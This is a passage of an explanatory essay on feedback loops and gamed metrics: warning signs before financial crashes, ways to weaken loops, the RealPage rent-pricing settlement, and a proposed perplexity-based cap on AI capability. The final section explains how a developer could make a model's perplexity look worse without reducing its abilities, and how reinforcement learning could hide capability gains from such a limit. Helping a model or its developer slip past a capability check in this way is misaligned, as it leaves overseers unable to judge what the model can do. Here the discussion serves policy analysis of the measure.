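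A warning system based on these prices would have signalled danger for most of a year and then stopped just before the crash. Anyone who took the lack of a warning as a sign of safety would have been badly wrong. The result also means that implied volatilities, which had been flat, were already skewed for a while before the crash made the skew permanent.

After 1987 the same sign gave a long false alarm. Bates found in *Post-'87 crash fears in the S&P 500 futures option market* that option prices between 1988 and 1993 implied large moves in the index that never came. Bates (2001) notes in *The Market for Crash Risk* that index options tend to overpredict volatility and jumps.

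One reason is that the price of insurance reflects more than the odds. Suppose a contract that pays $100 after a crash costs $8. That price seems to imply an 8% chance of a crash, but the true chance may be 5%, with buyers paying the other $3 because they especially fear a crash. The price also depends on the supply of insurance. Constantinides and Lian (2015), in *The Supply and Demand of S&P 500 Put Options*, argue that when the risk of disaster rises, customers want more puts just as the market makers who sell them run short of credit. A jump in price may therefore partly reflect the sellers' finances.

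Outside finance, a similar sign would be nursing homes starting to demand a deposit from patients with one particular insurer, to protect themselves in case it refuses to pay. This seems a sensible sign to watch for, but nobody appears to have tested it.

### Slower recovery from small shocks

Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, which researchers call *critical slowing down*. A ball in a bowl that is gradually getting flatter behaves the same way. It takes longer to roll back after each nudge, until a small nudge sends it over the rim. Researchers have found critical slowing down in lakes, colonies of microbes and records of past climates, which led some to hope that it would also give warning of financial crashes.

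To measure it, they first remove the long-term trend from a series such as daily share prices. They then estimate how much of today's deviation y is left over from yesterday's:

yₜ = λyₜ₋₁ + noise

If λ is 0.5, a shock of 8 shrinks to 4 the next day, then to 2 and 1. If λ is 0.9, it shrinks only to 7.2, 6.5 and 5.8. The variance of y is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − λ², so it is about four times as large when λ is 0.9 as when it is 0.5. Near a tipping point, both λ and the variance should therefore rise.

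In Hardt's model of retraining, the feedback strength β has the same role as λ, because each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by β. An institution whose forecasts recover more and more slowly from a disturbance may be approaching a β of 1, where there is no stable point. This follows from the formula, but nobody seems to have tested slowing recovery as a warning sign in practice.

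Tests on financial crashes have been disappointing. Diks, Hommes and Wang studied four crises in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* and scored the trend in λ from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. The theory predicts a rise before a crash. With 200 trading days of data, the trend was 0.78 before the 1987 crash, but −0.29 in Hong Kong before the Asian crisis of 1997, −0.67 on the Nasdaq before the dot-com crash of 2000, and −0.64 for the S&P 500 before the crisis of 2008.

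Even the apparent success in detecting the 1987 crash is doubtful. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) found no clear rise in λ before any major crash they studied, including 1987. They estimated λ over windows of 500 trading days, whereas Diks and colleagues used 100 or 250, so the result may depend on choices such as window length.

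Guttal and colleagues found that the variance of prices rose before all four major crashes of the Dow Jones index since 1900. They counted 16 such signals over 115 years and classified seven as false alarms. Seven is probably too few, since they count a signal that ended in May 1927 as a warning of the crash of October 1929. Another signal began in December 1995, more than four years before the dot-com crash, and an investor who sold then would have missed most of the boom.

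They suggest that crashes happen because shocks get bigger, not because the market gets closer to a tipping point. In the ball analogy, this is like shaking the bowl harder. The market's speed of recovery would then give no warning of a crash.

More recent crashes in cryptocurrency can be studied more closely. Many traders bet on bitcoin with borrowed money, and an exchange automatically closes their positions when losses use up too much of their collateral. These forced sales lower the price and trigger more forced sales, much as portfolio insurance may have done in 1987. On 10 October 2025, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions within a few hours.

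Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, tested seven such cascades with 39 settings for each measure. For most settings, λ for the price rose before five of the cascades but not before the other two, which followed sudden news about tariffs. In the October 2025 data, the signal seemed to be in traders' borrowing and orders instead of the price, but the pattern was reversed in August 2024, so a conclusion based on only one crash would have been wrong.

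Slower recovery can probably warn only of breakdowns that build up gradually. With just seven cascades, even that is a hypothesis.

### Unusually small variation in outcomes

A strong feedback loop makes results steady, so the steady results that managers usually welcome can be an early sign of breakdown. The fictional insurer's three patients needed stays that differed by up to 8 days throughout, but the range of their recorded stays fell to 4 days once the insurer ended payment on the forecast day, and to zero after enough retraining. An assessor should therefore compare the spread of recorded outcomes with the spread of an independent measure, such as how well patients can walk.

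A calm period can also make a later breakdown worse by encouraging people to take more risk. Khandani and Lo suggest that quantitative funds may have helped make the stock market less volatile before 2007, because many of them bought shares that had fallen and sold shares that had risen. The lower volatility then gave funds one reason to borrow more. Danielsson and Uthemann predict that AI will have a similar effect on finance, with smaller everyday fluctuations and more extreme events.

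Garcia Seuma's study has the only direct test of early warning signs. The variance of the ratio between aggressive buying and selling fell before all six cascades with suitable data, apparently because orders had become persistently one-sided. Compared with 300 ordinary moments, four of the six falls were among the most extreme 5%, and the other two were unremarkable. By definition, one ordinary moment in 20 would also meet that threshold, so someone who checked once a day would get about 18 false alarms a year, compared with seven major cascades in four years.

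The variance of share prices, by contrast, rose before the crashes that Guttal and colleagues studied, so it matters which quantity an assessor measures. Low variation can also be a good sign, for instance if hospitals have agreed on the best treatment.

### What financial supervisors are watching

Supervisors can ask many firms for data, so they are better placed than any single firm to notice crowding. The AFM, which supervises Dutch financial markets, lists shared data sources and models that behave alike among the structural weaknesses of markets that use AI. In *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the AFM also proposes setting clear accountability standards before firms deploy AI trading agents on a large scale, and asks whether supervisors need new powers to act when interactions between models disrupt trading.

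These are priorities for debate in what the AFM calls an exploratory study, so they are still some way from a working warning system. The Bank of England's 2024 survey found that about 75% of financial firms used AI. That is useful background, but supervisors can't use it to determine whether the firms' systems would all sell on the same day.

Danielsson and Uthemann want supervisors to go much further. They expect AI to compress crises that once took days or weeks into minutes or hours, which would leave no time to collect data after trouble starts. They propose that supervisors build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of private firms, and ask how the firms' systems would respond to a hypothetical shock. They concede that firms would learn to game this system, in line with Goodhart's law. They also warn that if supervisors tried to monitor every possible threat, most of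 the alarms would be false.

### Choosing triggers

Combining signs can reduce false alarms. If an institution has two independent alarms like the one at the start of this section and investigates only when both sound, they will sound together in about 8 of the 10 crisis years and 4 of the 420 quiet ones, so two thirds of the joint alarms will be genuine. But two signs from the same market often move together because they reflect the same mood. An insurer would learn more by combining signs from different sources, such as appeal results and a telephone survey of patients.

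The institution should set its triggers before it sees the data, because anyone who tries enough settings after a breakdown will find one that would have predicted it. The numbers below are starting points that each institution should adjust to its own records and costs.

| Sign | Data needed | Trigger for an investigation | Evidence or judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Growing gap** | The metric and an independent measure for the same random sample, every quarter | The gap widens by more than chance would explain, or about 7 percentage points with 400 answers each time | Evidence from mortgages that the gap can grow before a breakdown; the threshold is arithmetic |
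| **Fewer overrides, more reversals** | Overrides, appeals and a second review of randomly chosen refusals | Overrides halve within a year, but reviewers reverse at least as many refusals as before | Judgement |
| **Similar positions** | Returns, borrowing and holdings at many firms | Returns fall and borrowing rises two years in a row, or trades suddenly move prices much further | Evidence from August 2007, seen in hindsight; the thresholds are judgement |
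| **Shared AI errors** | Several models' answers to the institution's own cases | Two models share wrong answers at twice the expected rate | Evidence that models share errors; judgement that this could precede a breakdown |
| **AI systems that run together** | Responses of copied systems to a simulated shock | Most systems withdraw from a fund that is sound | Evidence from simulations only; the threshold is judgement |
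| **Dearer protection** | Prices of options, insurance, deposits or guarantees | The price goes above its range for the past year; a later fall does not end the investigation | Evidence from 1987, but also of long false alarms; the threshold is judgement |
| **Slower recovery** | Daily deviations from trend, or a series of retrained forecasts | None by itself; use it only to support another sign | Evidence mostly against it in financial crashes |
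| **Small variation** | The spread of recorded outcomes and of an independent measure | The recorded spread falls by a quarter while the independent one stays the same | Mostly judgement, with weak evidence from cryptocurrency |

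## Weakening the loop without causing the failure

Once an investigation confirms that a feedback loop is doing harm, the institution can weaken it in several ways. It can stop penalising staff who depart from the system's output, hide or delay the scores, make smaller updates, or train the model on data it did not influence. It can also use several models, change the metric, or withdraw the system. Some of these only slow the loop, and sudden withdrawal can cause the breakdown the institution wanted to prevent.

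### What each action does to the forecasts

In the earlier insurer example, patients need 20 days of care, need has a weight α of 0.1, and the feedback strength β is 0.85. If the insurer does nothing, its forecasts and its patients' stays both settle at 13.3 days. The table shows what five changes would do. It assumes that patients in a hold-out group, whom staff manage without a forecast, stay for the 20 days they need. It also assumes that letting staff disagree freely with forecasts would raise α to 0.5 and lower β to 0.45.

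| Action | Forecasts settle at | Other patients' average stay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 days | 13.3 days |
| Move the forecast only halfway at each retraining | 13.3 days | 13.3 days |
| Train on stays from a year earlier | 13.3 days | 13.3 days |
| Train on all stays, a tenth of them from the hold-out group | 16.2 days | 15.7 days |
| End penalties for departing from the forecast | 18.2 days | 18.2 days |
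| Train only on the hold-out group | 20 days | 19 days |

Smaller updates and older data delay the result without changing it. Regularisation, the penalty on large predictions, does change it, and here would make it worse. Smaller updates are more useful when predictions defeat themselves. If a traffic forecast has a β of −1.2, full retraining makes each error 1.2 times as large as the last, while moving halfway shrinks each error to a tenth of the last. But steadier forecasts don't always make outcomes steadier. If the school that helps pupils with a forecast below 50% moved its forecast only halfway each year, the forecasts would eventually alternate between about 33% and 67%, but all the pupils would still graduate one year and none would the next.

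Ending penalties for disagreeing with the model is usually the best place to start. It costs little, the institution can reverse it, and it lowers β itself. It also makes overrides more informative, because staff who risk their jobs by disagreeing will hide most of their doubts. The main argument against it is that staff may judge worse than the model, or favour some people over others. The α of 0.5 in the table is only an assumption, so the institution would have to check how staff use their discretion.

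Hiding the score helps when people follow it without being pressured to. Staff can write down their own estimate before they see the model's, which gives the institution two separate opinions on every case. This takes time, and the delay would be dangerous for something like a sepsis alarm.

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. One trained on the insurer's shortened stays would probably repeat the first model's error, even if another company built it.

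Changing the metric helps only temporarily. In the school district that Koretz and colleagues studied, maths scores were inflated again within a few years of a switch to a new test. Switching every few years also makes it hard to compare periods. Combining metrics is better if no single trick improves them all. An insurer that scored staff on both length of stay and returns to hospital would remove some of the reward for sending patients home too early, though staff could still neglect anything that neither metric measures.

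### Why sudden withdrawal can do harm

People arrange their work around a metric, even a bad one. Suppose the insurer has 2,000 patients in nursing facilities, and the model's forecasts spread their reviews over 20 working days, so staff handle 100 a day. If the insurer switches the model off and orders a new review of every patient within five days, staff would have to handle 400 a day, and many patients would get a hasty decision or none.

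People may also have lost the skills that the metric replaced. Mortgage lenders who had stopped interviewing applicants could not have abandoned credit scores in 2006 and immediately made sensible loans. And if contracts or regulations refer to the metric, withdrawing it can force many people to act at the same time. Many investors could hold only highly rated securities, so cancelling a large group of ratings at once would have made them all sell.

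It often helps to stop using a number for one purpose before abandoning it altogether. The insurer could immediately stop using the forecast to decide when payments end, but still use it to book home care. It could then withdraw the remaining uses in stages.

1. List everyone who relies on the output, including any contracts and schedules that mention it.
2. End penalties for departing from it.
3. Have staff make their own decisions for a few months, with the model's output recorded but hidden, until they can manage without it.
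4. Switch it off at a few randomly chosen sites and compare an independent measure, such as patients' recovery, with the other sites.
5. Extend the change, having decided in advance what result would bring the old system back.

Announcing a gradual change works better in an office than in a market. A fund that announces a gradual exit invites others to sell first. In October 1987, investors sold ahead of the sales they expected from portfolio insurers. Markets are therefore easier to fix during a calm period, before too many investors depend on the same rule. The Options Clearing Corporation's new way of calculating deposits was a precaution of this kind.

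### How recommended rents become data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to the owners and managers of apartment buildings. Its case is unusually useful because a court has ordered specific changes to a feedback loop. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets out the changes, and its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the reasons for them.

Before the settlement, the loop worked roughly like this. Each night RealPage collected data from its clients' records, such as the rents tenants paid after discounts, when their leases ended and how many people had applied. Its models estimated how likely people were to apply for an apartment or renew a lease, and the software recommended a rent. If the landlord accepted and a tenant signed, the new rent went into the next night's data, where it could influence recommendations to competing landlords.

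The government alleged that RealPage made it hard for landlords to reject its recommendations. According to the White House Council of Economic Advisers, the government claimed in its complaint that RealPage pressed landlords to accept recommendations automatically, and that anyone who rejected one had to give a separate business reason for each floor plan.

The complaint also described a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling". The software calculated a range from competitors' rents and could recommend a rent above the range but not below it. Suppose competitors' rents average $2,000 and the range extends $100 either way. Weak and strong months are equally common, and demand for an apartment would support a rent of $1,800 in weak months and $2,200 in strong ones. The floor lifts the rent in weak months to $1,900, so the average becomes $2,050. If every landlord uses the same software, $2,050 becomes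 the market average and the floor rises to $1,950. Rents keep climbing towards an average of $2,100, although demand hasn't changed. A landlord who compared the recommendations with the market would find that they matched.

The insurer's forecast harms patients. In the rental case, landlords may gain from the error at renters' expense, so the landlords, who see the recommendations, have little reason to object.

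### What the software did to rents

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, worked out which management companies had adopted pricing software between 2005 and 2019, partly from press releases and the companies' social media profiles. They compared buildings of similar quality in the same cities. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings priced with the software had lower rents and fewer empty apartments than the others. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they had higher rents and more empty apartments.

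The recession result is good evidence that the software helped landlords respond to the market, because landlords who were only coordinating would have had no reason to charge less than their rivals. The recovery result is ambiguous, since both explanations predict higher rents in a boom.

Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by comparing neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Better responses to demand should have moved rents and occupancy in the same direction. Higher costs in those neighbourhoods could also explain the pattern, so the economists modelled renters' choices in ten cities and tested two accounts of how landlords set rents. The data fitted better if users of the same software maximised their joint profit than if each maximised its own. The economists found no significant evidence of coordination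 between users of different software.

That last result is the best evidence here for using different models. It predates RealPage's purchase of its main competitor in December 2017, which gave RealPage over 95% of the landlords who used such software as customers.

The estimated cost to renters is $25 a month for each of 4.2 million apartments. That is about $1.3 billion a year, although the paper's figure is $1.5 billion. Six days after the date on the paper, Calder-Wang and Kim presented slides with an estimate of $53 a month. The Council of Economic Advisers had earlier estimated a cost of $70 a month in 2023, or $3.8 billion for the year.

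The White House figure is not independent confirmation, because its method builds on Calder-Wang and Kim's research and assumes the coordination between landlords that they tested for. It also uses later rents and averages for whole metropolitan areas, but leaves out landlords who didn't use the software and could charge more because their competitors did. Coordination probably raised rents, but the amount is still very uncertain.

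Some economists doubt even that. According to an argument published by PYMNTS, a full building can't take a competitor's tenants, so landlords gain less from coordinating when most apartments are occupied. Average occupancy in the United States was 94.3% in February 2026. Calder-Wang and Kim's model partly allows for this capacity limit by letting a landlord's costs rise steeply as a building fills.

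The meaning of the joint-profit result is also disputed, because landlords who know more about the market may charge different rents without coordinating. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate the effects of information and coordination by calculating which rents better information alone could explain. Its preliminary abstract gives no results yet.

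The choice of remedy depends on what causes the harm. If the cause is the sharing of private data, restricting that data should reduce the harm. But if the cause is many landlords following the same pricing rule, they could keep following it using public data.

### Which settlement terms weaken the loop

The settlement mostly restricts data and makes it easier to disagree with the software.

| Action | What the settlement requires | What could keep the loop going |
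|---|---|---|
| **End penalties** | RealPage may not discourage landlords from rejecting a recommendation, or reward them for accepting it | Landlords may still accept most recommendations |
| **Let users set automatic acceptance** | It must work only within limits that each landlord chooses | Landlords can choose wide limits |
| **Restrict live data** | Recommendations may not use other landlords' private data, with narrow exceptions | Landlords can still enter what they know about competitors |
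| **Delay training data** | Other landlords' data must be at least 12 months old and not from a current lease | Old rents may reflect earlier recommendations |
| **Use less local data** | Models may not use private data to identify differences between places smaller than a state | RealPage can add detailed public data |
| **Make guardrails symmetric** | The software must let landlords allow rents to go as far below the range as above it | Landlords can keep rents inside the range |

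The last row matters because a symmetric rule stops the upward drift in rents but doesn't necessarily undo it. If landlords in the earlier example let recommendations go $100 above or below the range, average rents fall from $2,100 back to $2,000. If they allow no movement beyond the range, the rule is just as symmetric, but rents stay at $2,100.

The 12-month rule makes sense because landlords can learn much less from year-old data about what competitors are doing now. But as with the insurer's year-old stays, the delay doesn't remove the influence of past recommendations.

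The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which campaigns for stronger competition, argues that the settlement doesn't deal with shared pricing rules. For example, RealPage could recommend a 20% increase to every client in a city, and each landlord, expecting competitors to get the same advice, could safely raise rents by 10%. This would require no private data, and it could happen even if landlords were free to reject the recommendation. The institute also complains that one ambiguous definition might let RealPage keep using all its clients' data. That reading seems unlikely, because the Justice Department states that live recommendations will use only public data or the owner's own private data.

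Other measures do more to keep landlords' decisions separate. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on the landlord Willow Bridge describes a proposed ban on agreeing with competitors to use the same pricing product. New York's law goes further and broadly prohibits rent-setting software that uses several unrelated landlords' data, even if the data are public, according to Albertson, Ensign and colleagues in *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*. That would weaken the loop more, but it could also prevent the quicker rent cuts that Calder-Wang and Kim found in the recession.

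The settlement also staged the changes. RealPage had to immediately stop rewarding acceptance. It had 60 days to stop its advisers from passing on private data, and 180 days to retrain its models and redesign the software. To limit disruption, the Justice Department also let it keep some survey data from before October 2024. An institution with a replacement ready can move faster. Cortland, a landlord with its own pricing software, had only 30 days to switch to it under a separate Justice Department settlement (2025).

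### Whether the settlement has worked

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. It lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four, and a monitor will check compliance for at least the first three. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty to the government.

WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina was still pursuing its own claims. In a separate case in Tennessee, a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

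There seems to be no published evidence yet on whether the settlement has lowered rents. The early comments differ, and all come from parties with an interest in the answer. The Justice Department told the court that the deal fully resolves the problem. RealPage told ProPublica that it had "already made or planned" the changes, and one of its lawyers said that the company's use of data had led to lower rents. *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025), an article by the law firm Morris, Manning & Martin, told landlords they could carry on "mostly with business as usual".

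Repeating Calder-Wang and Kim's comparison of neighbourhoods would give better evidence than simply comparing rents before and after the settlement. Rents change for many reasons, and RealPage may have made some changes before the settlement. If the settlement is working, rents should depend less on how many nearby buildings use the same software. Researchers could also compare cities that have local bans with similar places that had no ban at the time. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic rent pricing litigation expands under new state and local laws* (2026) lists bans that took effect in San Francisco in October 2024, San Diego in June 2025 and Berkeley in January 2026.

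The American Antitrust Institute asked the government to monitor rents and reopen the case if they stay too high. The settlement lets the government seek further measures for five years, but its monitor's job is to check that RealPage follows the rules. RealPage could follow every rule without rents falling, so someone other than the monitor has to measure rents.

### Questions to ask before adopting a metric

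A loop is easiest to prevent before anyone depends on the metric. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a metric.

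To calculate it, a tester shows the model a text and notes the probability p that it gave to each word that actually came next. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) For N words,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

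The measure takes little computation, can show small improvements, and can be applied to newly written text that no model has seen. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thought it would be easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions.

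A limit on ability would reverse the usual incentive, because a developer would want its model's perplexity to look worse. The developer could easily do this by halving the probability of every likely word and spreading the remainder thinly over thousands of unlikely ones. The perplexity in the example would double from 4 to 8, but the model would still rank the same words first and could write the same answers. A tester with full access to the model might detect this particular trick.

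Reinforcement learning is a harder problem because it involves no deception. It can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out a plan without making it better at predicting ordinary text. If laboratories responded to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, their published perplexity would level off while their models kept improving, and the limit would appear to be working. The relation between perplexity and ability would break down because people had begun to rely on it, as Goodhart's relation between money and interest rates did.

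Nobody has yet put the proposal into practice, so these are predictions. They suggest questions worth asking about any metric before an institution adopts it.

| Question | For a limit based on perplexity |
|---|---|
| What is the underlying goal? | Keeping AI systems within limits that people can manage safely |
| Who will want to move the metric, and which way? | Laboratories near the limit, upwards |
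| What is the cheapest way to move it? | Changing the model's probabilities but not its abilities |
| Why has it tracked the goal so far? | Laboratories wanted both better predictions and more capable models |
| What will people do more of instead? | Reinforcement learning, and perhaps giving models more tools or more time to reason |
| What independent measure could expose a gap? | Outsiders' tests of what models can do, using tasks the laboratories have not seen |
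| How can people stop using it? | An expiry date, set before laws and contracts refer to it |

The laboratories could still use perplexity as one measure among several. An agreement could require outside tests of every model that stays under the limit, and suspend the limit if those models keep improving at difficult tasks while their perplexity stays the same.
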